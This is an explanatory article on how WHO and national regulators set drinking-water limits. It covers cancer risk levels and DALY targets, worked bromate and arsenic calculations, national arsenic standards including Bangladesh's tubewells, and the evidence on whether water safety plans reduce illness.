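The usual assumptions are an adult who weighs 60 kg and drinks 2 litres a day, with 20% of the tolerable intake allotted to water and the rest left for food, air and other sources. Suppose that rats show no harm at 10 mg per kilogram a day. Dividing by the normal safety factor of 100 gives a TDI of 0.1 mg per kilogram, and the guideline value is:

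0.1 × 60 × 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6 mg per litre

If bottle-fed babies are the people most at risk, WHO assumes a weight of 5 kg and 0.75 litres a day. A baby drinks far more for its weight than an adult, so the value is much lower:

0.1 × 5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.75 = 0.13 mg per litre, which WHO would round to 0.1

The share allotted to water is partly a matter of policy. WHO used to allot 10% when it lacked good data on other sources, but it decided this was excessively cautious and raised the default to 20%. The change doubles a guideline value without any new evidence about the chemical. Many older values still assume 10%, because WHO updates the share only when it reassesses a chemical. In 1984 it allotted 1% to most pesticides, according to the WHO Regional Office for Europe (1987). It may allot up to 80% to a chemical that people take in almost entirely through water.

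### Chemicals that damage DNA

Assessors assume that carcinogens that damage DNA have no safe dose, so they have no tolerable intake to put into the formula. Instead, they fit a curve to the number of tumours at each dose, usually in laboratory animals, and follow it down to the dose that corresponds to the chosen risk.

WHO generally uses the linearized multistage model, which is based on the idea that a cell turns cancerous in several steps. In the model, the probability of a tumour at dose *d* is:

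P(d) = 1 − exp[−(q₀ + q₁d + q₂d² + …)]

The term q₀ represents tumours that would occur anyway. At very low doses, the terms with d² and higher powers become negligible, so the added risk is approximately q₁ × d, a straight line. For the slope q₁, assessors use the steepest value statistically compatible with the data, normally the upper 95% confidence limit, rather than the best estimate. This is why WHO describes the resulting risk as an upper bound.

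The model does not account for the body's ability to break down a chemical, repair DNA or destroy abnormal cells. WHO therefore considers the model cautious, and warns that the values it produces are less precise than those based on a tolerable intake.

Whether WHO applies the one-in-100,000 risk level to a carcinogen depends on how assessors think the chemical causes cancer. Some chemicals cause tumours in animals only by injuring an organ so badly that its cells keep dividing to repair it. A dose too low to injure the organ should then cause no cancer, so WHO can set a tolerable intake instead. In 1987 the WHO Regional Office for Europe noted that straight-line models had often led to much lower acceptable concentrations than safety factors would have, with substantial consequences for water suppliers. The judgment about how a chemical causes cancer can therefore matter more than the choice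 between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

### From rats to a bromate value

Bromate forms when a waterworks uses ozone to disinfect water that contains bromide, a natural salt. WHO's value for bromate comes from an experiment in which male rats drank water containing potassium bromate and developed tumours of the kidney, the thyroid and the membranes that line body cavities. WHO used a variant of the usual model that also takes account of when the tumours appeared. The upper-bound slope was 0.19 per mg per kilogram of body weight a day, meaning that each additional milligram per kilogram a day would raise the lifetime risk of cancer by at most 19 percentage points if the relationship stayed linear up to that dose.

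The daily dose for a risk of one in 100,000 is:

0.00001 ÷ 0.19 = 0.000053 mg per kilogram

For a 60 kg adult who drinks 2 litres a day, this becomes:

0.000053 × 60 ÷ 2 = 0.0016 mg per litre, or 1.6 micrograms per litre

WHO rounds this to 2 micrograms per litre. Other extrapolation methods gave values between 2 and 6, so the choice of method could have tripled the result.

The published guideline value is neither of these. WHO set it at 10 micrograms per litre and marked it as provisional, because of the limits of treatment and laboratory methods. Running the calculation in reverse gives the upper-bound risk at that concentration:

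0.010 × 2 ÷ 60 × 0.19 = 0.000063, or about six in 100,000

### What the level allows

In a city of a million people, the one-in-100,000 level means at most about ten extra cancers in 70 years, or one every seven years. Bromate at its provisional value would cause at most about 63 over the same period, or nearly one a year.

Because the level applies to each chemical separately, the risks can add up. If the water contained five carcinogens, each at its one-in-100,000 concentration, the upper bounds on risk would total five in 100,000.

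WHO considers the safety margins in most guideline values large enough to cover interactions between chemicals, and it points out that most contaminants are not continuously present at or near their guideline values. It recommends a combined check for a few groups of similar chemicals, such as the trihalomethanes, which are by-products of chlorination, and nitrate and nitrite. A supplier divides each chemical's concentration by its guideline value and adds up the results, which should not exceed 1. Two related chemicals, each at 60% of its guideline value, would fail this check, although each would pass on its own. WHO does not set a limit on the combined cancer risk from everything in the water.

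### "Arbitrarily selected"

The 10⁻⁵ risk level appeared in the first edition of the *Guidelines* in 1984. A task group that met in Ottawa in November 1980 to set values for organic chemicals used the multistage model for seven of them and, tentatively, for three more. WHO said in the text that the risk level was a convention. It did not derive the level from accident statistics, the risks people already accept, or the cost of treatment.

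Much of what is known about this choice comes from a later review. In May 1987, 15 specialists from nine countries met at Medmenham, England, to advise WHO on revising the values. Their report, published by the WHO Regional Office for Europe, found that the 1984 edition gave little justification for the model or for using an upper confidence limit. According to that edition, readers could "readily" calculate the risk at other concentrations, but it did not explain exactly how.

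The 1984 values were also less exact than a risk of 10⁻⁵ suggests. WHO had rounded them to a scale on which each step was about three times the one before, without a clear rule for when to round up or down. As a result, the risk at a published value could be up to three times higher or lower than the stated level. Some values included an allowance for people eating fish that had accumulated the chemical. The specialists wanted to drop this allowance because exposure from fish varied so much from place to place.

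The specialists agreed with the 10⁻⁵ level but, rather than look for a better justification, wanted WHO to make its arbitrariness "still more explicit" by labelling it a default assumption. They also proposed replacing the term "acceptable risk" with "reference risk", to avoid political and semantic arguments and leave countries freer to choose another level. In their view, WHO could not possibly justify one level of risk for the whole world, so national authorities should be responsible for accepting the default or departing from it.

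This is more candid than presenting the number as a scientific finding. A shared convention is also practical, because it applies the same risk level to all DNA-damaging carcinogens and a country that prefers another level can easily convert the values. Deriving the level carefully might not have helped much anyway, given how uncertain the risk estimates are.

But a default works only if countries consider whether to depart from it. The Medmenham report observed that some had taken the guidelines literally, without taking account of local conditions. WHO still expects this to happen. It does not set formal values for some chemicals that occur only at harmless concentrations, partly because some states might copy the values into their standards unnecessarily. WHO leaves governments to judge whether a 10⁻⁵ risk is tolerable, so when a government copies a value based on that level without discussion,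 nobody has argued that the risk is tolerable.

### A millionth of a healthy year

A cancer risk level cannot be used to decide how much diarrhoea is tolerable. In preparation for the third edition of the *Guidelines*, *Quantifying public health risk in the WHO Guidelines for Drinking-Water Quality* (Havelaar and Melse, 2003) argued for a single upper limit on tolerable risk that would apply to every hazard in the water and be measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Analysts calculate DALYs by multiplying together the number of people affected, the duration of the illness and a weight for its severity, which runs from 0 for good health to 1 for death. For a death, the duration is the number of years the person would otherwise have lived.

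Rotavirus, for example, is a common cause of diarrhoea in small children. In a rich country, nearly all patients have a week of mild diarrhoea with a weight of 0.1, which comes to about 0.002 DALYs per case. About 15 in 100,000 die, each losing some 70 years of life, which adds another 0.0105. With a small amount for severe but non-fatal illness, the average case comes to 0.0125 DALYs, more than four-fifths of it from the rare deaths.

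In 2004 WHO adopted its ceiling of 10⁻⁶ DALYs per person per year. To show that this roughly matched the old cancer level, it used the example of kidney cancer, the disease it associated with bromate. It assumed that the cancer begins at 65 on average and kills 60% of patients, at a cost of 11.4 DALYs per case. Spreading a lifetime risk of 10⁻⁵ over 70 years gives:

(10⁻⁵ ÷ 70) × 11.4 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ DALYs per person per year

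The old level therefore allows about 60% more harm from kidney cancer than the new ceiling. The two would match for a cancer that caused 7 DALYs per case. The difference is acceptable for figures this uncertain, but the new target has no firmer basis than the old one. WHO started its calculation from 10⁻⁵ and got a result near a round number, and it gives no separate argument for a millionth in the passage that introduces the ceiling.

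Under the same ceiling, WHO tolerates many more cases of a mild disease than of a severe one. For watery diarrhoea that kills one patient in 100,000, it calculates a tolerable risk of one in 1,000 a year, or roughly one in ten over a lifetime. That is 10,000 times the tolerable lifetime risk of cancer.

Measuring harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) is most useful when reducing one danger increases another. Ozone kills *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that chlorine does not reliably destroy, but it can also produce bromate. According to WHO, researchers have used DALYs to compare the infection risk with the cancer risk from bromate and estimate the net benefit of ozone. A waterworks that considered only the cancer risk level might use less ozone and make more people ill. WHO warns against this because the risks from disinfection by-products are extremely small compared with those of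 inadequate disinfection.

The DALY ceiling has had less influence on the values for chemicals, because researchers often know too little about which diseases a chemical causes and how severe they are. For infections, countries can adopt the ceiling directly, as Australia did in *Health-based targets*, part of the guidelines from its National Health and Medical Research Council. A poorer country may reasonably start with a ceiling ten or a hundred times higher if people there already catch many of the same diseases from food or from each other, since even perfect water would barely reduce the total amount of illness.

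The cancer risk level also seems unchanged in the latest revision. Water Online (2026) reported in June on a new edition of the *Guidelines* that replaces the 2022 one. WHO's summary of the main changes covers microbes, small water supplies, water safety plans and pesticides used against disease-carrying insects, but mentions no change to the cancer risk level or the method of calculating values for chemicals.

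### Which level countries choose

WHO expects national standards to differ from its own values "both in scope as well as in risk targets", and argues that modest, realistic goals may achieve more than overambitious ones. The standards for two carcinogens show how far countries have departed from WHO's values. One of them, benzene, is a component of petrol and causes leukaemia. Studies of exposed workers and animal experiments both support WHO's value for it. The concentrations below are in micrograms per litre.

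| | Approach to cancer risk | Benzene | Bromate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | One in 100,000, or a feasible level if higher | 10 | 10 |
| New Zealand | One in 100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Canada | Between one in 100,000 and one in a million, subject to feasibility | 5 | 10 |
| European Union | Stricter than WHO for some carcinogens | 1 | 10 |
| United States | Goal of zero, then a feasible limit | 5 | 10 |

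New Zealand uses WHO's default risk level of one in 100,000. Health Canada regards a lifetime risk between one in 100,000 and one in a million as "essentially negligible", but also considers whether suppliers can measure and remove the chemical. The European Union's limits for benzene and the industrial solvent 1,2-dichloroethane are a tenth of WHO's values, so by WHO's estimate each corresponds to a risk of one in a million. For 1,2-dichloroethane, the EU limit is 3 micrograms per litre and WHO's is 30.

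The United States starts from a health goal rather than a tolerable risk level. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets this goal without considering cost. For chemicals that are known or likely to cause cancer in humans, the goal is normally zero, because the EPA assumes that no dose is safe. The EPA then sets a legal limit as close to the goal as is feasible, taking cost into account. Since 1996 it has also been able to set a looser limit if the benefits of the feasible one would not justify the costs.

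A goal of zero lets regulators avoid declaring any number of cancers tolerable, but the limits they set can still allow some risk. By WHO's estimate, the American limit for benzene allows a risk of up to one in 200,000. The American method has the advantage that a limit can become stricter as treatment improves, even if nobody's view of tolerable risk has changed. Its disadvantage is that the accepted risk depends on a judgment about technology and cost, so it differs from one chemical to the next and is known only once the limit is set. WHO states the risk first, which makes it easier to see when a value departs from it.

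For bromate, all five use the same value of 10 micrograms per litre despite their different methods, including those that would prefer a lower risk. A stricter risk level leads to a stricter standard only where suppliers can meet it.

Even where they can, the gain may be small. Moving from one in 100,000 to one in a million would prevent at most nine cancers per million people over 70 years, and only if the water would otherwise have contained the chemical at the higher concentration throughout. For a contaminant that suppliers rarely find, a tenfold stricter limit may prevent almost no cancers but still require more sensitive laboratory tests.

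Some chemicals are much further from the reference level than bromate. Arsenic's provisional guideline value carries an excess skin cancer risk of six in 10,000, 60 times the level WHO normally uses, according to a table from the second edition of WHO's guidelines reproduced by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

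## Drinking water: the provisional arsenic guideline and national limits above it

Arsenic dissolves into groundwater from rock and sediment, and people who drink it for years are more likely to develop cancer of the skin, lungs and bladder. WHO's guideline value is 10 micrograms per litre. The estimated risk at that level is far above the one in 100,000 that WHO normally uses for carcinogens. WHO marks the value as provisional because many waterworks would struggle to reduce arsenic further and some laboratories cannot reliably measure lower concentrations. Forty countries allow more than 10 micrograms per litre, and nearly all of those allow 50.

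### The risk at 10 micrograms per litre

When WHO set the value in 1993, it calculated that a limit based on health alone would be 0.17 micrograms per litre, according to Frisbie and Mitchell (2022), in *Arsenic in drinking water*. If that concentration carries WHO's usual risk of one in 100,000, and the risk rises in proportion to the concentration, the risk at the guideline value is:

10 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 59 in 100,000, or about six in 10,000

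This matches the figure for skin cancer in the second edition of WHO's guidelines. It also agrees with a 1988 US EPA estimate, which the National Academies report as three to seven extra skin cancers per 100,000 people for each microgram of arsenic per litre.

WHO could not have expected anyone to meet a limit of 0.17 micrograms of arsenic per litre, because natural water generally contains 1 to 2 micrograms per litre, according to its *Arsenic in Drinking-water* (2011). Many unpolluted rivers and wells would have exceeded the limit about tenfold.

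Later assessments focused on lung and bladder cancer and estimated higher risks. The newest American assessment is EPA's *IRIS Toxicological Review of Inorganic Arsenic* (2025), and Canada's is in Health Canada's *Draft Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality, Arsenic* (2025). The last column of the table below shows the concentration that would correspond to a risk of one in 100,000, assuming that risk is proportional to concentration.

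| Assessment | Cancers counted | Lifetime risk at 10 micrograms per litre | Micrograms per litre for one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 1988 | Skin | 3–7 in 10,000 | 0.14–0.33 |
| WHO, 1993 | Skin | 6 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| US National Research Council, 2001 | Bladder and lung | 30 in 10,000 (women), 37 in 10,000 (men) | 0.03 |
| State of California | Bladder and lung (deaths only) | 25 in 10,000 | 0.04 |
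| EPA, 2025 | Bladder and lung | 18 in 10,000 | 0.06 |
| Health Canada, 2025 | Lung | 70 in 10,000 | 0.01 |

By EPA's new estimate, the cancer risk at the guideline value is 180 times WHO's usual level. The ratio would be higher if EPA's figure were an upper bound, which WHO normally uses, rather than a central estimate. EPA's upper-bound slope for the two cancers combined is more than twice its central slope.

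The assessments also disagree. Health Canada's estimate of lung cancer risk is seven times EPA's, although both agencies pooled human studies and published within a few months of each other. WHO warned in 2011 that such estimates might be too high. Nobody knows enough about how arsenic causes cancer to justify extrapolating the risk in a straight line down to low concentrations, and some toxicologists believe there is a threshold below which it does not cause cancer.

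The evidence on arsenic is better than for most carcinogens in drinking water. WHO extrapolated its value for bromate from rat studies, while arsenic has caused cancer in large numbers of people. EPA's latest analysis also relied mainly on studies that included people exposed to less than 100 micrograms per litre, so estimating the risk at lower concentrations requires much less extrapolation.

Heart disease and diabetes may be greater dangers than cancer. EPA estimates that a lifetime of drinking water with 10 micrograms of arsenic per litre causes an extra 110 cases of heart disease and 129 of diabetes per 10,000 people, more than ten times the number of cancers. A limit derived only from a cancer risk level would not account for these diseases.

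### From 200 to 10

WHO's first figure for arsenic, in 1958, was 200 micrograms per litre, which it cut to 50 in 1963. In 1971 it called 50 a "tentative limit", noting that some studies suggested arsenic caused cancer but that nobody had proved that arsenic in drinking water did. The routine laboratory methods of the time could not reliably measure concentrations below 50. WHO kept 50 in its first *Guidelines* in 1984 and reduced it to 10 in 1993, by which time the link with skin cancer was established.

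The value has stayed at 10 µg/L since 1993, but WHO's reason for calling it provisional has changed. In 1993 WHO cited the difficulty of measuring arsenic at low concentrations. The third edition of the *Guidelines*, as quoted by GreenFacts, cited scientific uncertainty about the risk. In 2011 WHO again cited the difficulty of measurement, along with the difficulty of removing arsenic from water.

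For a time, the number also seemed to have a basis in health. A joint committee of WHO and FAO had set a tolerable intake of 15 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a week, or 2.14 a day. WHO's usual formula for a tolerable intake converts this to:

2.14 × 60 × 0.2 ÷ 2 ≈ 13 micrograms per litre

WHO could round this to 10. The committee later withdrew the tolerable intake because it was close to a dose that might raise the risk of lung cancer by half a percentage point, 500 times WHO's usual risk level. WHO kept the guideline value on practical grounds and added that suppliers should keep arsenic as low as reasonably possible.

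### Limits in 195 countries

WHO does not require governments to report their drinking water standards, so Frisbie and Mitchell searched for them in laws, official gazettes and the catalogues of standards agencies. They found arsenic limits for 176 of 195 countries.

| Limit (micrograms per litre) | Examples |
|---|---|
| 5 | Denmark |
| 7 | Sudan |
| 10 | Most of Europe, the United States, Japan, Brazil, Nigeria, Vietnam |
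| 10, or 50 if there is no other source | India |
| 20 | Uruguay |
| 50 | Bangladesh, Pakistan, Nepal, Russia, Cambodia |
| 100 | Ecuador |
| 300 | Namibia |

Two official documents give limits of 1 and 500, for Grenada and Paraguay, but Frisbie and Mitchell think both are misprints.

The 40 countries with limits above 10 µg/L had about 2.5 billion people in 2019, or 32% of the world's population. That total depends heavily on how the survey classified two countries. China accounts for more than half of it, and the survey lists China at 50 based on a 2006 standard. If China now applies a limit of 10 everywhere, the total falls to about a billion. The survey lists India at 10, but India also has a fallback limit of 50, and including it on that basis would add well over a billion people.

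Many of these billions of people live where there is little arsenic in the ground, so not all of them drink contaminated water. Frisbie and Mitchell cite an estimate that at least 226 million people in 56 countries are exposed to unsafe concentrations in water and food.

Richer countries tend to have stricter limits. Average income per person was about $17,700 in countries whose limits met WHO's value and $5,400 in those whose limits did not. But Burundi, with an income of $261 per person, has a limit of 10 µg/L, while the Bahamas, with nearly $35,000, has 50 µg/L. A government can adopt a strict limit at little cost if it does not test wells or pay for treatment, so a limit of 10 µg/L in a poor country is weak evidence of how much arsenic is in the water people drink.

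### The tubewells of Bangladesh

Rural families in Bangladesh drink mostly from tubewells, which are narrow pipes sunk into the ground and fitted with pumps. The water is usually free of the microbes that make pond and river water dangerous, but much of it contains arsenic from river sediments. Tests revealed high concentrations in 1993, the year WHO lowered its guideline value. A paper listed in WHO's *Water Sanitation and Health* calls the contamination "the largest poisoning of a population in history".

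About three million of the five million wells sunk into these sediments for public supply are thought to be contaminated, and up to 70 million people are affected, according to *Arsenic Removal from Groundwater by Solar Driven Inline-Electrolytic Induced Co-Precipitation and Filtration*, a report on a field trial in neighbouring West Bengal. *Chemical Safety and Health*, a WHO web page, cites an estimate of nearly 43,000 deaths a year in Bangladesh from long-term exposure. Among 70 million people, that would be about six deaths per 10,000 a year, six times the level at which Britain's HSE considers public risk intolerable. This rate is only approximate because the two figures come from different sources.

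Many early studies of arsenic compared districts by the average concentration in local wells and did not measure how much any one person had drunk. Researchers designed the Health Effects of Arsenic Longitudinal Study to avoid this problem. Since 2000 they have enrolled more than 20,000 adults in Araihazar, a rural area of Bangladesh, and followed them for 15 to 20 years. Doctors interview and examine the participants and collect urine samples, which show how much arsenic each person has recently taken in. Because the measurements begin before most of the illnesses develop, the researchers can be more confident that the arsenic came first.

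People differ in how they process arsenic. *Genetic variation in the FMO and GSTO gene clusters impacts arsenic metabolism* used genetic data from participants in this study and in a related trial, and traced part of the difference to two groups of genes. WHO's experts also consider the cancer risk likely to be significantly higher in people who eat too little protein, so estimates for well-fed Americans may be too low for rural Bangladesh.

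Other evidence is weaker. Lee, North and colleagues (2025), in *Arsenic exposure is associated with elevated sweat chloride concentration and airflow obstruction*, found that Bangladeshi adults with higher exposure were more likely to have obstructed airways. Because they examined people at only one point in time, their study cannot show that arsenic caused the obstruction. In 2011, WHO's experts found that studies of arsenic and children's mental development were inconclusive, but by 2025 EPA had concluded that arsenic probably harms this development.

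### The argument for keeping 50

Bangladesh kept its limit of 50 µg/l in its 2019 standard. The main argument for keeping it is that a stricter limit would make many more wells unacceptable without providing other water. If people went back to untreated ponds, they would avoid a risk of cancer decades later but face diarrhoea now, and WHO warns against replacing one danger with another in this way. WHO also acknowledges that many countries may be unable to meet even its provisional guideline of 10 µg/l.

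Suppose a village has three wells, containing 5, 30 and 200 micrograms of arsenic per litre. California estimates about 2.5 cancer deaths per 10,000 people for each microgram per litre, so the lifetime risks of dying from cancer due to the arsenic are roughly 12, 74 and 500 in 10,000. A family that moves from the worst well to the middle one avoids 85% of its risk. Health workers could send the family to either of the better wells under a limit of 50, but only to the best one under a limit of 10, and that well might be too far away or too small to supply everybody.

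This is a good reason to deal with the worst wells first, but not to call the middle well safe. Its users have a risk six times higher than their neighbours at the best well, and under a limit of 50 nobody has to tell them. Arsenic concentrations vary so much over short distances that most villages in the affected river deltas have both good and bad wells. WHO suggests painting them different colours so that people can share the good ones. With a third colour for wells between 10 and 50, families would know about the risk without losing their only source. India's two-part limit follows similar logic.

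Sharing wells is harder where few of them are clean. Villages can also drill into deeper layers with little arsenic, collect rainwater for part of the year or filter water at home. Many household filters in Bangladesh fail early because phosphate in the water competes with arsenic for space on the filter material. Most rural households there would rather share a clean well or drink sand-filtered surface water than treat water from their own well.

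Frisbie and Mitchell argue that poor countries can afford stricter limits, partly because testing has become cheaper. A laboratory method from 2005 detects arsenic at 7 micrograms per litre with equipment that many laboratories already have. Cheaper tests would help a village find the well with the least arsenic, but the village would still need another source of water if all its wells had too much.

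### The American choice of 10

The United States also had a limit of 50 micrograms per litre until 2001. EPA's health goal for arsenic is zero, and in 1999 the agency considered 3 micrograms the lowest concentration per litre that laboratories could reliably measure. After weighing costs against benefits, it proposed a limit of 5 in 2000. It raised this to 10 after public comment, over the objections of its scientific advisers, who wanted a lower limit. Public water systems had to comply from 2006.

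The EPA rule seems to have worked. ISHN's *EPA reg helped reduce arsenic in U.S. drinking water* describes a study that compared arsenic in the urine of 14,127 Americans between 2003 and 2014, adjusting for diet and smoking. Research reported by Ensia (2021) suggests that lowering the limit from 50 to 10 µg/L prevented 200 to 900 cancers a year.

Places with naturally high arsenic, such as Albuquerque and Tucson, bore much of the cost. The government gave water systems financial help and some freedom in how they met the limit, according to Oregon State University's *Tougher arsenic standard shows desired effect*. An American utility that exceeds the limit can install treatment or blend in cleaner water while its customers keep using the same tap, but a Bangladeshi family whose well exceeds it may have to carry water from somebody else's well.

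The US federal limit covers only public water systems, and an estimated 2.1 million people drink from private wells with high levels of arsenic. Arsenic levels in public systems remained disproportionately high in the Southwest and in Hispanic communities, according to Environmental Health News' *Southwest US communities and Hispanics most likely to have arsenic-laden water*. New Jersey and New Hampshire have since adopted the limit of 5 micrograms per litre that EPA originally proposed.

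### Is a provisional value worth having?

Setting the guideline at a level countries can reach has saved lives that a purely health-based value probably would not have. If WHO had recommended 0.17 µg/L, nearly every water supply would have exceeded the guideline, and governments could not have used it to decide which supplies to improve first. WHO recommended 10 µg/L instead, and 134 countries now have that limit. California estimates that arsenic causes fatal bladder or lung cancer in one in 81 people who drink water containing 50 µg/L all their lives, and in one in 400 at 10 µg/L.

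People mistake 10 μg/L for a safe level. Frisbie and Mitchell suspect that many regulators do not know it is provisional. WHO has added to the confusion by stating in a leaflet that "human health effects are unlikely" where arsenic is below the guideline value, and PreventionWeb, a United Nations site, repeats the sentence. This is true for any one person, since even a risk of 18 in 10,000 is small, but readers would be unlikely to guess that this risk is 180 times the one WHO normally uses.

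WHO could correct this by printing the health-based concentration, or the estimated risk, beside the provisional value wherever it appears, and by stating what would lead it to lower the value. Well-equipped laboratories can now measure arsenic at lower concentrations without much difficulty. Removing it is still difficult, especially for small supplies, although WHO accepts that careful operators can reach 5 µg/L or less. There is a good case for expecting large waterworks in rich countries to reach that level, while keeping 10 µg/L as a goal for villages that have not yet met it.

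Canada may soon take the first of these steps. In 2006 it adopted a limit of 10 µg/L, which it openly called a "risk management decision" above the health-based value, and in 2025 Health Canada proposed cutting the limit to 5 µg/L. The public draft states that the new limit would still leave a risk of 3.5 lung cancers per 1,000 people, and explains that the limits of treatment prevent a lower value. Health Canada expects significant costs, particularly for small communities. In June 2026 Canadian Water Network's *What's new in Canada's drinking water quality guidelines?* (2026) still listed the final arsenic guideline as work for 2026–2027.

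## Drinking water: from testing the product to water safety plans

Arsenic levels in a well usually change slowly, and the harm takes years, so an occasional test is a fair guide to the danger. But microbe numbers can jump within hours of heavy rain or a burst pipe, and a single glass can make someone ill. The third edition of WHO's drinking-water guidelines, published in 2004, included a chapter on water safety plans, which suppliers use to find and control hazards from source to tap instead of relying on tests of the finished water.

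### What a sample can miss

The usual test is for *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the guts of people and animals. Finding it proves recent faecal pollution, but water can pass the test and still carry the parasite *Cryptosporidium*, because chlorine kills *E. coli* far more easily than it kills the parasite. The laboratory also needs about a day to grow the bacteria, and by then people have drunk the water.

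Samples are also few and small. Suppose that sewage leaks into a water main for six hours, and that the supplier takes four samples of 100 ml at random times in a 30-day month. The chance that at least one of them coincides with the leak is:

1 − (1 − 6/720)⁴ ≈ 3.3%

Even a well-timed sample may contain no bacteria. If the polluted water has one *E. coli* per litre on average, scattered at random, the chance of finding any in 100 ml is:

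1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

Both things have to happen, so the four samples have about a 0.3% chance of revealing the leak. Daily sampling would raise that to 2.4%.

Testing for *Cryptosporidium* directly does not solve the problem. WHO calculates that the ceiling of 10⁻⁶ DALYs corresponds to about one oocyst, the parasite's hardy egg-like form, in 79,000 litres. If the water contained ten times as many, a laboratory that examined 1,000 litres would still find none 88% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the water met the ceiling, the laboratory would have to examine about 240,000 litres and find no oocysts.

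In the spring of 1993, *Cryptosporidium* passed through one of Milwaukee's two treatment plants and made an estimated 403,000 people ill. Tests of the treated water found no coliforms, the group of bacteria that includes *E. coli*, and the water met the standards then in force. But cloudiness, which is simpler to measure, was unusually high in the water leaving the plant from about 23 March, a sign that particles were getting through the filters. The city did not tell people to boil their water until 7 April.

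### From a health target to a treatment requirement

Pathogens are easier to count in raw water, where there are more of them. A supplier can measure them there and calculate how many the treatment has to remove. WHO gives the example of a river with ten *Cryptosporidium* oocysts per litre. Working back from the ceiling for one person:

0.000001 DALYs a year ÷ 0.0015 DALYs per case ≈ 0.00067 illnesses a year

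0.00067 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.00095 infections a year, because 70% of infected people fall ill

0.00095 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.0000026 infections a day

0.0000026 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 0.000013 oocysts a day, because each one swallowed has a one in five chance of causing infection

WHO assumes that people drink a litre of unboiled water a day, so 0.000013 is also the tolerable number per litre. Dividing the raw water's ten by this number gives the removal needed:

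10 ÷ 0.000013 ≈ 770,000

The treatment may therefore let through about one oocyst in 770,000. Engineers express this as a reduction of 5.89 logs, where each log is a division by ten. Logs from successive treatments add up, so filters that remove 99.9% of oocysts (3 logs), followed by an ultraviolet lamp that disables 99.9% of the rest (another 3 logs), would give 6 logs, slightly more than required.

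That is true only while both are working. If the lamp is off for 1% of the year (less than four days), 1,000 times as many live oocysts get through on those days. The average for the year is then 11 times what the designer intended and more than eight times the tolerable level. An engineer who averaged the log reductions instead would get 5.97 and conclude that the plant had passed. WHO warns against averaging log reductions because the risk depends on the average number of pathogens people swallow, and a few bad days can account for most of them.

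However, WHO leaves major storms and floods out of the average for raw water. Including them would force suppliers to pay for heavier treatment all year, so WHO prefers emergency measures such as switching to another source. This saves money, but outbreaks often follow heavy rain, so a plant can meet its calculated requirement and still depend on its emergency plan when people are most likely to fall ill.

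The same ceiling also demands far more of poor countries. For ten rotaviruses per litre of raw water, the requirement is 5.96 logs in a rich country and 7.96 in a poor one, a hundred times as much removal. In poor countries 1,000 cases cost 480 DALYs rather than 14, because many more children die, and 17% of the population is susceptible rather than 6%:

(480 ÷ 14) × (17 ÷ 6) ≈ 97

These requirements are all given to two decimal places, but they are not that exact. The estimated chance of infection per organism comes mainly from experiments on healthy adult volunteers, and the example does not account for people with weak immune systems, for whom *Cryptosporidium* is especially dangerous.

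### The steps of a plan

The method behind water safety plans comes from the food industry, where manufacturers control the critical points in production instead of relying on inspection of the finished food. WHO describes the steps for water suppliers of every size, including villages with a hand pump.

If a town draws its water from a river below a cattle farm, for example, the supplier's team first describes the whole system, including the farm, the treatment plant and the pipes. It then lists what could go wrong, such as manure washing into the river or an ultraviolet lamp failing, and ranks each hazard by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. A flood that could infect thousands of people may rank above a taste problem that draws complaints every month.

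Next, the team chooses control measures for the serious hazards, perhaps a fence along the river as well as the filters and the lamp. It must gather evidence that each measure can do what the plan assumes, a step called validation. It also sets operating limits that staff can check quickly, such as a maximum cloudiness after the filters. Meters can track cloudiness continuously, while a fence may need inspecting only once a month. According to *New Perspectives in Monitoring Drinking Water Microbial Quality*, suppliers can also measure chlorine, pressure and dissolved oxygen in real time. When a reading crosses its limit, staff correct the fault or stop the supply before unsafe water reaches anyone. A strict limit on cloudiness, with a duty to act on it, could have shortened the outbreak in Milwaukee.

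Operating limits serve much the same purpose as the limits on altimeter errors in aviation. Testing for *E. coli* continues, but to verify that the whole plan is working. An independent agency audits the plan, and WHO wants that agency to have the power to compel a supplier to act.

### Do the plans reduce illness?

Iceland was one of the first countries to require water safety plans. In 1995 it classed drinking water as food, which obliged utilities to control hazards systematically, and by 2009 utilities serving about 80% of the population had plans. Gunnarsdóttir, Garðarsson and Sigmundsdóttir (2014), in *Áhrif gæðakerfa vatnsveitna á lýðheilsu*, compared diarrhoea cases at seven health centres before and after the local utilities introduced their plans. The median fell by 14%, from 1.60 to 1.37 cases per 1,000 people a month. Average rates fell at six of the seven centres, and the fall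 was statistically significant at five. Pneumonia, which does not spread through water, did not follow the same pattern at the three centres with suitable data, so a change in record keeping is a less likely explanation for the fall in diarrhoea.

The evidence that diarrhoea fell is stronger than the evidence that it fell by 14%. The researchers pooled the monthly rates, and one centre supplied 117 of the 358 months before the plans but only 32 of the 638 months afterwards, so the medians before and after describe different mixes of centres. The two largest falls were at centres with less than two years of data from before the plans.

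Iceland's outbreak record also provides some support for the plans. All 12 waterborne outbreaks recorded between 1997 and 2010 occurred at small utilities without a plan, but small utilities may have had other weaknesses too.

Icelanders mostly drink untreated groundwater. In *Water quality, compliance, and health outcomes among utilities implementing Water Safety Plans*, Setty, Kayser and colleagues looked for similar benefits at five places in France and Spain where suppliers treat and chlorinate the water. They analysed about 240,000 samples and 1.2 million sensor readings. Compliance with quality limits and internal targets improved at most places. Three places had usable health data and a nearby comparison area without a water safety plan.

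| Change in acute gastroenteritis | Area with a plan | Comparison area | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First French site | +7% | +11% | −4% |
| Second French site | −12% | −13% | +1% |
| Spanish site, plan for treatment and pipes | +37% | +4% | +32% |
| Spanish site, plan for pipes only | +42% | +4% | +37% |

Only the 4% reduction was statistically significant, and barely so. Even if the plans had no effect, four independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time. The increases in Spain were significant among adults, but they are hard to attribute to the plans because water quality there generally improved. They are also based on about 1,300 hospital cases, compared with 278,000 cases at the first French site. The study gives little reason to think that the plans changed rates of everyday stomach illness where the water was already good.

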